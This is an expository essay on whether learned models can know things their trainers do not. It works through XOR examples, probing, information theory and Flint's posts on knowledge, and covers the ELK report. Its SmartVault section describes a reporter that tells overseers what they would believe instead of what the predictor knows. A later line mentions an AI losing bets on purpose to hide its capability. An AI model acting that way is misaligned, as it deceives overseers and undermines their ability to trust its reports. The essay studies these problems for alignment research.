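# Which learned models know things their trainers do not

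## What the question asks, and the five kinds of model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the procedure by which a computer sets those numbers so that the formula fits a body of data. People choose the data, the type of formula and the training procedure, but not the numbers, and in a large model they usually cannot tell what any particular number is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

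A trained model can therefore predict, compute or state something that the people who trained it did not know. People disagree about how complex a model must be before it can be said to know such a thing. Some would say that a straight line fitted to rainfall figures already knows something the statistician who fitted it doesn't, because it may forecast rain better than the statistician can. Others would say this only of a neural network, or of a language model that can put its finding into words, and others think it is a mistake to say that a formula of any size knows things. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "know", but the kinds of model also differ in what they can represent and in how much of the result a person can read off.

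### Trainers, labels and held-out data

In this report, "the trainer" means the people who choose the data, the model and the training method. The trainer's knowledge is whatever these people know or can work out unaided. Owning data does not add to that knowledge. For example, a hospital group may hold a million patient records, but its analysts may have read only a few dozen. If two common drugs interact badly in patients over eighty, the records may imply this without anyone at the hospital suspecting it.

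The trainer is also distinct from the label source, which is the person, measuring instrument or other model that supplies the answers the model learns to reproduce. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on transcripts of chess games, so the players were the label source, and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. A trainer who is bad at chess would lose to the network even if it only matched the average player, so beating the trainer is easier in this case than beating the label source.

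A single training set-up can use two sources of labels, one easier to fool than the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, learns from recordings what the vault's camera will show next. Another, the reporter, learns from human answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If a thief tampers with the camera, the human labellers may keep answering "yes", while the predictor must account for the tampering to predict the next picture correctly. Latent knowledge is information like this, which a model has worked out internally but its trainer cannot see from its outputs or by reading its parameters. Getting a model to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a 2022 online exchange about ELK, people asked how simple a model can be and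 still have latent knowledge.

A model might simply have stored its training examples, so before asking what it knows, we need evidence that it has learned something beyond them. The usual test is to set aside part of the data before training, then compare the model's predictions on that held-out part with the true answers. This test is easy to spoil. If an analyst tries fifty models and reports the one with the best held-out score, some of that score is luck, because the held-out data was used to choose the model. Even when the test is done properly, a good score shows only that the model's rule carries over to new cases of the same sort, not what the rule is.

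### Three ways to exceed a trainer

Sometimes the model knows more only because it was trained on more data than the trainer has read. The fact is in the records, or in a simple count of them, but the trainer hasn't looked. With enough time to read the records, the trainer would learn it too.

Sometimes no single record contains the fact, but it follows from many records taken together, and the trainer has not drawn the inference. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) only on distances between known cities and places with labels like "City 50337". When asked which city a label stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, though no training document had named it. A person could also work out the city from the distances, using a map, in an afternoon.

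Sometimes the model has a skill that the trainer lacks and could not learn by reading the records. The chess network is an example if its trainer plays badly.

These kinds overlap. Zhang and colleagues traced the chess network's advantage largely to having it pick its most probable moves, which filters out the blunders that individual players make. Its apparent superior skill therefore comes partly from pooling many players. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, isolated this effect with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. When each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts, a small language model trained on the writings of a hundred of them still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts made different errors but agreed when they were right. The paper also describes how a model can surpass its sources by relying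 on each expert mostly in that expert's own field, or by combining facts that no single expert held together. All three routes draw on what the sources collectively had, so a skill that none of them had even in part would be a different kind of case.

### One rule, five kinds of model

Researchers often plant a rule in the data so that they can check whether a model has learned it. A very simple rule is enough to show how the five kinds of model differ. In this example, there are two inputs, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, y = x1·x2. The answer is +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. This is exclusive or (XOR) in a slightly different coding. Whoever planted the rule knows it, so the trainer in what follows is someone who received the data without being told the rule.

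With only four possible cases, there would be nothing to hold out for testing. So suppose the records also contain twenty irrelevant columns of +1s and −1s. There are then about 4.2 million possible combinations, and a thousand records cover almost none of them.

**Linear regression** predicts y by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results to a constant. The best-fitting weight on x1 depends on how x1 and y vary together, and over the four cases their product is +1, −1, +1 and −1, which sums to zero. The same is true of x2. Apart from noise, the fitted model therefore gives both inputs zero weight and predicts the average, 0, for every case. No other weights would work either. The model's scores for the two cases where the inputs agree add up to twice the constant, because the weights cancel, and its scores for the two cases where they differ add up to the same total. To classify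 all four cases correctly, the first total would have to be positive and the second negative. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the point geometrically by noting that no single straight line separates the two classes.

The trainer could fix the regression by adding a column for x1·x2, which would get a weight of 1, but someone has to think of that column first. Grosse's lecture notes, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, list this as a weakness of the approach, along with the number of columns it may need.

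**A decision tree** sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests and attaches a prediction to each final group, or leaf. A tree that tests x1 and then x2 on both branches expresses the planted rule exactly, with one of the four answers in each leaf, and anyone could read the rule from it. Finding that tree is harder because the usual training method is greedy, which means it picks whichever test most improves the predictions at each step. Testing x1 alone doesn't improve them, since half the answers are +1 on either side, and the same is true of x2. If these were the only two inputs, a program that split anyway would find the rule at the next step, but when there are also twenty irrelevant columns, it has no basis for choosing x1 or x2 first.

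*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proved that for rules like this one, greedy training needs a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even when the data contain no errors. Searching all possible trees would need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but such a search is rarely feasible. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) shows that looking just two tests ahead can recover the rule. So a kind of model may be able to represent a fact but almost never learn it in training.

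**A kernel method** predicts the answer for a new case by measuring its similarity to each stored training case and taking a weighted sum of the stored answers. The predictions depend mostly on the choice of similarity measure. A polynomial kernel of degree 2 gives the same results as comparing cases on all their inputs, squares and pairwise products, but without writing those products out. The planted rule is one of the 231 pairwise products of the 22 inputs. A trainer who picks this kernel includes all of them and may never have thought about any.

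**A small neural network** builds its own intermediate quantities. Between input and output sits at least one hidden layer, a stage whose values nobody specifies in advance; Grosse gives this as the reason for the name. Two hidden units are enough here, each of which adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Let the first unit compute x1 + x2 and the second −x1 − x2. Adding the two results and subtracting 1 gives |x1 + x2| − 1, which matches the product in all four cases:

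| x1 | x2 | y = x1·x2 | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

*Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) works out the equivalent network for inputs of 0 and 1 and notes that two such units is the minimum.

This network does no multiplication, and other networks can get the same four answers with a different formula, such as 1 − |x1 − x2|. For the inputs 0 and 0, which never occur in the data, this formula gives +1 and the earlier one gives −1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit networks on XOR from random starting points and got six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.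 A trainer could not tell from a perfect held-out score which solution a network had learned.

**A transformer**, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, has many layers and learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. If it is trained on the records as lines of text, it may learn to fill in y, as the small network does. It might also say, if asked, that y is +1 whenever the inputs match. *Connecting the Dots* found that models trained only on the inputs and outputs of simple arithmetic functions could often write the function as a line of code, though they struggled with more complicated ones.

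However, a model can learn to follow a rule without learning to state it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, each a set of five numerical weights. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters already followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated when asked bore little relation to its choices (0.25). After three times as much training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to describe its preferences. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report their preferences accurately.

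More training can also make a model better at following constraints but worse at stating them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a ban on certain ingredients from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing those constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

### Probes and interventions

If a model's words are an unreliable guide to what it has learned, one can look at its internal values instead. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a given fact from those values. In the two-unit network, the hidden values add up to 2 when the inputs agree and 0 when they don't, so even a linear probe can tell perfectly whether the inputs agree. A linear probe on the raw inputs would fail, for the same reason that linear regression did, so the probe's success depends on what the hidden layer has computed.

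Other facts are lost by that stage. When the inputs differ, both hidden units are zero, so no probe could recover which input was +1.

Probes can mislead in two ways. First, a flexible probe may compute a fact itself instead of reading it from the network. A probe with two hidden units of its own could "find" the product in the raw inputs, where it has not yet been computed. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with a probe trained on random labels, which shows how much a probe can achieve through flexibility alone. Second, a network may contain a fact without using it. If we added a third hidden unit that equals 1 when x1 is +1 and 0 otherwise, but has no effect on the output, a probe could still read x1 from it without error.

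Telling the two situations apart requires an intervention, which means changing an internal value on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. Setting the idle third unit to any number leaves the output unchanged. But if the network receives two +1s and we force its first hidden unit from 2 down to 0, the output flips from +1 to −1. We can also copy the first unit's original 2 from that case and insert it while the network is processing +1 and −1. The output then becomes +1, as though the inputs agreed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same kind of swap to a transformer that classifies sounds.

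A negative result is weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that a large network may carry the same information along a second path, so removing one copy changes nothing even though the network relies on that information. A probe also needs examples already labelled with the fact in question, which are easy to get for a planted rule but hard to get for a fact that nobody knows.

### Four views of knowing

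People could agree on every number above and still disagree about which of the five models, if any, knows the planted rule. On one view, a model knows more than its trainer as soon as it predicts held-out cases better than the trainer can, whatever its internal structure. On another, hidden knowledge begins with models that have hidden layers, because training, rather than a person, determines what the values in those layers stand for. A more demanding view requires something like belief, an internal state that marks claims as true or false and that the model uses in producing its output. On the last view, every model is an instrument, like a telescope, and nobody knows anything new until a person has checked and understood the result.

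## The view that any model that predicts better knows more

Suppose a statistician uses ten years of daily records to fit a straight line that predicts the next day's rainfall from air pressure. The line is defined by two numbers, a slope and an intercept. On this view, the line knows something the statistician doesn't if its forecasts are better than the statistician's.

Part of the case for setting the bar this low is that a higher one is hard to justify. A small neural network can represent rules that a line can't, but on many questions a line does well enough, and simple regressions have out-forecast experts in some studies. If a line and a network give the same forecasts of rain, anyone who credits only the network with knowledge needs a reason other than predictive accuracy. We also credit a farmer who is reliably right about the weather with knowing something about it, without examining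 the farmer's brain.

### Knowledge as belief caused by information

Many philosophers have analysed knowledge as true belief backed by good reasons, and a regression has no reasons. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) dropped the requirement for good reasons, partly so that a frog or a dog could count as knowing things, and defined knowledge as belief caused by information.

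A signal carries the information that something is true if the probability that it is true is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F, but it carries none about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. Information in this sense is objective, and a thermometer carries it whether or not anyone reads it.

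The information must also cause the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, a pause and three more. If any knock would have convinced you it was your friend, you don't know who is at the door, even if you are right.

For Dretske, belief requires more than information. A photograph of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple, along with information about its colour, its size and the orange beside it. The belief that the object is an apple includes only the first of these. A computer that merely passed on everything it received would recognise nothing. The internal state must also have acquired the function of carrying that particular piece of information, as happens when a child learns from examples and corrections what a bird is. A state can fail to perform its function, which is how a child who calls an aeroplane a bird can have a false belief.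 Beliefs also combine with desires and purposes to guide behaviour.

A fitted line meets several of these conditions. It reduces thousands of readings to a single forecast, it was fitted through a kind of correction against examples, and it can be wrong. But it has no desires for its forecasts to combine with, which matters to those who think knowing requires something like belief.

Dretske's demand for a probability of 1 is a more immediate obstacle. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, he denies that you can know from that alone that a ball just drawn is red. On his view, you also can't know that your ticket will lose a fair lottery with a million tickets. A rain forecast that is right 80% of the time is much less reliable than either prediction.

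Dretske had reasons for not lowering the threshold. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry each of two facts with probability 0.91 but not the two together, and a message could be lost along a chain of copies even if every copy met the threshold. Anyone who wants to say that the fitted line knows something can therefore either say it knows only that days like this one are wet 80% of the time, or ask how much of the information it has rather than whether it has it.

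### Measuring information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty of an outcome, called its entropy, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes on average to find the outcome out. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.6. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average:

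I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, so rainfall carries as much information about pressure as pressure does about rainfall.

Dretske thought such averages missed what matters about a message, which is its content. We can average the amounts of information in the news of a grandmother's stroke and the news of a daughter's wedding, but the two pieces of news have no average content. Likewise, a figure in bits can show how much a model has picked up about the rain without showing what it has picked up.

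A second difficulty is that mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't break the code. The paper proposes an alternative, predictive V-information, which limits the observer to a family V of predictors and measures how much better the best of them can predict Y with X than without it. If V includes every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V includes only linear predictors with errors of a fixed size, and Y is a single number, it equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

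### The forecasting contest

On this view, a model knows more than its trainer if its forecasts score better than the trainer's on a fixed set of questions.

Let the question each day be whether tomorrow will be wetter than the median day, so that half the answers are yes. The trainer has no idea and always says 50/50. The model puts 80% on one answer or the other, and that answer is right on 80% of days. A standard penalty is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The trainer pays 1 bit every day. The model pays 0.32 bits when it is right and 2.32 when it is wrong, which averages out as

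0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The model therefore gains about 0.28 bits per case. If its mistakes are as common on wet days as on dry ones, this is also the mutual information between its forecasts and the weather.

The penalty depends on how confident the model is as well as how often it is right. If a model put 99% on the same answers and was still right on only 80% of days, its penalty would be about 1.34 bits a day, worse than the trainer's uninformed guess. Even the well-calibrated model does worse than the trainer on the days it gets wrong. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the single-case version of V-information can be negative, as it is on those days, which means that the model would have done better to ignore its input.

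We choose the questions and the penalty before the contest and use held-out cases. The model and the trainer see the same inputs for each case and commit to their probabilities before anyone looks up the answers. If only the model gets a barometer reading, it may win because of that extra input, so the win doesn't show that it knows more than the trainer.

The contest also needs enough cases. The standard error of the model's lead is about 0.18 bits after twenty days, so a lead of 0.28 bits could easily be luck. After a hundred days, the standard error is 0.08 bits. The held-out days must also resemble the days the contest is meant to cover, since a line that wins over ten ordinary summers may lose in a drought. A win applies only to the questions asked, so the line can beat the statistician at predicting rain even though the statistician knows far more about nearly everything else.

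### Which trainer does the model have to beat?

The trainer in this example had nothing to go on. The result changes if the trainer has first spent time with the records, or with the fitted line itself. Suppose that someone who studied the records by eye would reach forecasts of 70% that are right 70% of the time:

| What the trainer has done | Trainer's forecasts | Model's gain per case |
|---|---|---|
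| Nothing yet | 50%, right half the time | 0.28 bits |
| Studied the same records | 70%, right 70% of the time | 0.16 bits |
| Read the fitted line | 80%, right 80% of the time | 0 |

The middle row depends on how long the trainer studies. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on a set of data can increase its mutual information with anything else. The line therefore contains no information about rain that wasn't already in the records, and a trainer with unlimited time and patience would always do at least as well as any model trained on the same data.

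Real trainers run out of both. Xu and colleagues show that computation, such as decrypting a message, can increase V-information but not mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable, while *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes it as creating information, in a sense defined for observers with limited computing power. Either way, the model's lead over a trainer with the same data comes from computation that the trainer has not done, so a comparison between them has to specify how much time the trainer gets.

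A fitted line and a large network differ most in the last row. The statistician can read the line's two numbers, work out its forecast in seconds and predict as well as it does, and may even predict better by also looking out of the window. A person can't do the same by reading a network's billions of parameters. But a trainer who may use a computer to do the network's arithmetic can copy its forecasts, and could tie with any model this way, so the comparison is informative only if it is limited to what people can work out unaided.

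The first row is enough for this view, which is about what the model has that the trainer lacked when training ended. But this standard is so low that a table of average monthly rainfall could meet it. Anyone who says that the knowledge stays hidden from the trainer has to show that the model still predicts better than the trainer after the trainer has read the model.

### Flint's four failed definitions

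Whether better prediction amounts to knowledge is a further question. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of online posts, Flint (2021) looked for a definition of knowledge in purely physical terms. Flint asked how we could check someone's claim that knowledge is accumulating in one corner of a sealed shipping container with plants, animals and computers inside. The practical worry was about trained systems, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that had unexpectedly built up a model of human psychology. Flint considered four definitions and rejected them all.

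The first is resemblance. A chart on an old sailing ship looks like the coastline, and the likeness improves as work on the chart continues. But the same chart stored in a computer's memory doesn't look like a coastline, and a slope and an intercept don't look like weather.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the chart is stored. Suppose a computer in the container uses a camera to find an object and records its position. If we ran the scene many times with the object in different places, we could measure how closely the computer's memory tracked the position. But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case and leaves tiny traces there, so the case gains mutual information with the object's position too. By the same reasoning, a rock in orbit gains a great deal of mutual information with human affairs from light reflected off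 the Earth. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, denies that this is knowledge, because the traces are not "useful and accessible".

The third definition counts only information held in what Flint calls a digital abstraction layer, which groups a system's detailed physical states so that the current group is enough to predict the next one. For example, we can follow a computer program by knowing which memory cells are high and which are low, without tracking single electrons. Stray marks on a rock don't form such a layer, so they no longer count. However, a machine that records every camera image has at least as much mutual information with its surroundings as one that turns those images into a compact model. Replacing the recordings with the model could therefore never count as a gain in knowledge under this definition, although the model is what would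 worry the vacuum cleaner's owner.

The last attempt defines knowledge by its effect on action. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, imagines a go-kart whose computer monitors the track and plans each turn. If we froze the world as the kart entered a right-hand bend and swapped in a left-hand one, the kart would take the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally badly either way, even if it carried a recorder that stored everything. The drop in performance after the swap thus measures how far a system had fitted its actions to its particular surroundings. But suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate chart and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depended on the chart, so by this definition the crew accumulated no knowledge, which Flint finds hard to accept.

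The forecasting criterion avoids some of these examples. A rock and a video recorder make no forecasts, so they can't predict better than anything else. But a chemistry textbook makes no forecasts either, and it seems perverse to say that it contains no knowledge. We could score the book and a reader together, but Flint answers that a sufficiently intelligent reader might also work out chemistry from an ordinary rock.

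### Starting from a basic definition

One commenter on the series suggested accepting that the rock has knowledge. Knowledge in the most basic sense could be mutual information, with richer kinds built on top of it. In this scheme, an object has know-how to the extent that it can take part successfully in some pattern, as a screw does with a threaded hole of the right size. It learns if experience makes it better at reaching a goal, and information is accessible to it if the information helps it reach that goal. The rock then has the most basic kind of knowledge and almost none of the accessible kind. Flint liked the simplicity but objected that someone now has to define a goal in physical terms.

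That is a serious gap in a theory meant to apply to any corner of a shipping container, but it matters much less when comparing a model with its trainer, because the contest supplies the goal of forecasting the answers to these questions. Abram Demski's later post *Teleosemantics!* offers another way to exclude the rock. Mutual information is symmetric, but a map is about the land and not the other way round, because someone adjusted the map to fit the land. Training also adjusts a fitted line, since a computer chooses its slope and intercept to match the rainfall. The rock is excluded because nothing adjusted it to match human affairs.

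Other replies develop the idea of accessibility. One commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* thought that Flint had treated the lost chart and the data recorder inconsistently, since we could board the ship and read the chart or retrieve the recorder and play back its data. The two differ in how much computation each needs before it helps anyone steer. Another commenter proposed counting the questions that an observer could answer with access to an object, up to some maximum effort, which Flint called "really spot on". An observer could in principle answer more questions with laboratory apparatus than with its raw data, and more with the data than with a textbook, but could answer the useful ones with far less work using the textbook. V-information makes a similar idea precise by limiting which predictors the observer may use.

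I find these replies persuasive against the rock, but they also make knowledge relative to an observer and a budget of effort.

 That price is bearable in a comparison with a particular trainer, who is an observer with a budget.

A forecasting contest can also miss knowledge that a model has. When a commenter called duck_master proposed testing for knowledge through bets, Flint replied that an AI system might lose bets on purpose to seem less capable than it is, and wanted a method that looks at a system's internals and doesn't rely on its answers. A win is therefore better evidence than a loss, because a model that beats its trainer on enough fresh cases has information that the trainer lacked, while a model that loses may still have information that never reached its forecasts. This can hardly happen with a fitted line, which computes its forecast from its inputs using only two numbers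 that anyone can read.

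## The view that hidden knowledge begins with hidden layers

On this view, a model can know things its trainer can't see only if it has a hidden layer. A fitted line forecasts rain from air pressure with one multiplication and one addition, so it has no intermediate results to inspect. A network with a hidden layer does compute intermediate results, and nobody decided what they should stand for.

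A version of the view appeared in early 2022 in the comments on a prize announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*. The Alignment Research Center, which produced the ELK report, was offering $5,000 to $50,000 for new ways to train a model to report what it knows. It also invited questions, even "dumb" ones. One reader asked whether there was any existing model, perhaps a small language model, whose latent knowledge we can be fairly sure we know in full.

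One person answered no for "any small-but-interesting neural network". For linear regressions on features (input columns) that people had chosen, the same person thought the question somewhat philosophical, "though I'd say yes". They added that ELK only starts to apply to fairly smart models, which can talk about hypothetical situations, and invited Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, to correct the answer.

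According to another reply, linear regression has no latent knowledge, and neither does logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. But on this view there is latent knowledge "even for a fully linear 3 layer neural network", or for a two-layer network that solves many related problems, and such models also raise the conceptual question of what it means to know what they know.

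The two replies agree about regression less than they seem to. Answering "yes" to the reader's question means that we know everything a regression knows, so a regression could still know something. According to the other reply, it has no latent knowledge.

The remark about smart models leaves open the possibility that simple ones know things too. The practical reason given for studying smart models was that they "definitely know" many more things, so it is easier to notice when a training method has failed to get an honest answer out of them. According to the same discussion, the spirit of the problem applies even to very tiny models.

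Nobody in the exchange argued for putting the boundary at the first hidden layer. The ELK report argues that an accurate model can know more than it shows, but its example is a far more capable system than a three-layer linear network.

### Why the vault's predictor seems to know

The vault in the ELK report, called the SmartVault, is a building full of sensors and machinery that could stop a thief if someone worked out how to operate them. Its owner can't work that out, so they train the predictor to forecast what the camera would show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program carries out the actions whose forecast video gets the highest rating.

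The search program may choose a disastrous plan. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the forecast video looks as good as one in which the diamond stays put. Christiano and colleagues considered adding more cameras, or cameras that watch each other, but thought a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all.

The predictor's forecast is correct even for this plan, since the camera will show a diamond. To make it, the predictor had to follow a long series of actions to a point where the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues argue that it could not have done this without in some sense "knowing" about the tampering.

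Christiano and colleagues made the argument more precise with a Bayes net, a diagram of possible facts in which arrows run from each fact to the facts that depend on it. Each fact has a probability given the ones that point to it. Suppose the predictor fills in the first part of the video and the planned actions, works out how likely everything else in the diagram is, and reads off the rest of the video. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must affect the probabilities somewhere in the diagram. They expected real models to be much messier, but they wanted a training method that would work in every case they could describe, including this one.

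They listed features that together would strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they did not define knowledge. The question has to be about something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. The model has to understand how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation must also track the thing in question, and this tracking must be part of why the model predicts well. They left the final judgement in each case to people.

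### Direct translators and human simulators

The reporter, which is meant to reveal the tampering, bases its answers on the predictor's internal values. The owner trains it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to the people who label the answers. The owner hopes it will also answer correctly in cases those people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and reports which description fits. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It infers from the video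 and the planned actions what a person who saw them would believe.

The two give the same answers until somebody hides a theft well enough. In each case below, the question is whether the diamond is still on its pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
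| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with correct labels, so both reporters can get perfect training scores. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

To get labels for harder cases, a person can operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. The operator knows which trick to look for, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer will make mistakes in training. But a reporter could imitate an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. It would match the operator's labels and still miss a trick that only the AI could devise.

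Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some solution would work in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its ELK contest and awarded $274,000, with no prize above $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* gave counterexamples to all the main types of proposal.

One of these types used the predictor's internal values to tell the two reporters apart. In one example, a thief commits a series of robberies, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each one after that, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator answers "no" for both. The human simulator switches from "no" to "yes", because a person watching the tenth would notice nothing.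 Some entrants therefore suggested penalising a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal values barely change.

Similar internal values need not represent similar situations. If a predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, inserting "not" changes the stored values only slightly but reverses the meaning. In another counterexample, a predictor keeps a running list of claims, so where it stores a fact depends on what else it has detected and in what order. A reporter that always reads from the same place would often miss the fact.

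### A hotel chain that never counted its guests

A simpler example shows what a hidden layer adds by itself. The argument below for the 2022 boundary is a reconstruction, and neither commenter wrote it.

Suppose that a chain's hotels are always full. For each hotel, the records give the number of single rooms (x1), double rooms (x2) and parking spaces (x3). They also give the number of towels the hotel washes each day (y1) and the daily change in its stock of soap (y2). Every guest uses three towels and one bar of soap. If s is the number of guests, then

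s = x1 + 2·x2, y1 = 3s and y2 = −s.

The chain has never recorded s, and the analyst who trains the models hasn't thought of it.

With enough varied records and no errors in them, linear regression finds the right weights for each result:

W = [[3, 6, 0], [−1, −2, 0]]

The first row gives the weights for towels and the second the weights for soap. For a hotel with 10 single and 5 double rooms, the regression adds 30 and 30 to get 60 towels, then adds −10 and −10 to get a change of −20 bars of soap. It never computes the number of guests, which is 20, as an intermediate step.

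Now suppose the analyst trains a network with one hidden unit on the same records. The network is fully linear: it only multiplies by weights and adds, without replacing negative totals with zero as the XOR network did. The hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the three inputs, and each prediction is a multiple of that sum. The network can predict the towels correctly for every hotel only if the three incoming weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0. The hidden value is therefore c·s for some nonzero c, and the outgoing weights are 3/c and −1/c. The network thus has to compute the number of guests, up to a choice of scale.

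The model now contains the number of guests as a single value that both predictions depend on, although nobody asked for it. If we lower that value from 20 to 15 (taking c = 1), the towel forecast falls to 45 and the soap forecast changes to −15. The regression has no such value. If we halve one of the two 30s it adds to forecast towels, the towel forecast also falls to 45, but the soap forecast stays at −20.

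The hidden value is also useful for new tasks, which may be why the 2022 reply mentioned networks that solve many related problems. Suppose each guest eats two eggs and the chain wants to predict eggs as well. If we keep the hidden unit as it is, the network needs only one new weight, and a single record of 20 guests and 40 eggs is enough to find it. The regression would need a new row with three unknown weights, which takes at least three records to find.

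Sharing also reduces the number of weights to fit. With 1,000 inputs and 200 tasks that all depend on the same five quantities, a regression has 200,000 weights, while a linear network with five hidden units has 6,000. With few records and noisy measurements, the smaller model would usually predict better.

### The same predictions without the hidden unit

In the hotel example, however, the regression and the network compute the same function, so they give the same prediction for every possible hotel, including hotels unlike those in the records. Anyone who judges knowledge by what a model can predict has to say that the two models know the same things.

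The analyst can also get most of the network's advantages from the regression. From one record, the analyst can learn that eggs are two thirds of towels, and then predict eggs by applying that ratio to the regression's towel forecast. When there are many tasks, the analyst can save weights by requiring the rows of the regression's table to be combinations of a few shared rows, the same restriction that a narrow hidden layer imposes.

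The intervention shows a difference between the two calculations, but it doesn't show that the network has hidden knowledge, since the number of guests isn't hidden. Anyone can get it by dividing the towel forecast by three or by dropping the minus sign from the soap forecast. The incoming weights also show how to calculate it, with one guest for each single room and two for each double. At most, the analyst might not recognise the number as a count of guests.

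The reply's wording leaves it unclear whether the network needs a hidden layer. People usually count layers of weights, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Some count layers of values, including the inputs, which would leave no hidden layer. A two-layer linear network that solves many related problems would then be just a regression with several outputs, such as the hotel table, and its shared structure would be that one row of the table is a multiple of the other.

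### Hidden units that could have been different

With more than one hidden unit, it also becomes unclear what a linear network has computed. Write V for the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and U for the table from the hidden units to the predictions. The whole network multiplies its inputs by W = UV. If M is any table of numbers that mixes the hidden values in a reversible way, and M⁻¹ is the table that undoes the mixing, then

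W = UV = (UM⁻¹)(MV).

A network with weights MV and UM⁻¹ therefore has different hidden values from the original but makes exactly the same predictions.

Suppose that the hotel network has two hidden units, one equal to the number of single rooms and the other to the number of double rooms. Neither is the number of guests. The outgoing weights are 3 and 6 for towels, and −1 and −2 for soap. Now let M add twice the second unit to the first:

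| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Weights for towels | Weights for soap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | x1 | x2 | 3, 6 | −1, −2 |
| After mixing | x1 + 2·x2 | x2 | 3, 0 | −1, 0 |

After mixing, the first unit equals the number of guests and the second has no effect on either prediction. If we judge by single units, only one of the networks computes the number of guests, even though their towel predictions are always the same.

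A linear probe could read the number of guests from either hidden layer, by adding the first unit to twice the second in one network and by taking the first unit alone in the other. But it could read the number just as well from the raw inputs, so its success doesn't show what the hidden layer has contributed. In the XOR example, by contrast, a linear probe succeeded on the hidden layer and failed on the inputs.

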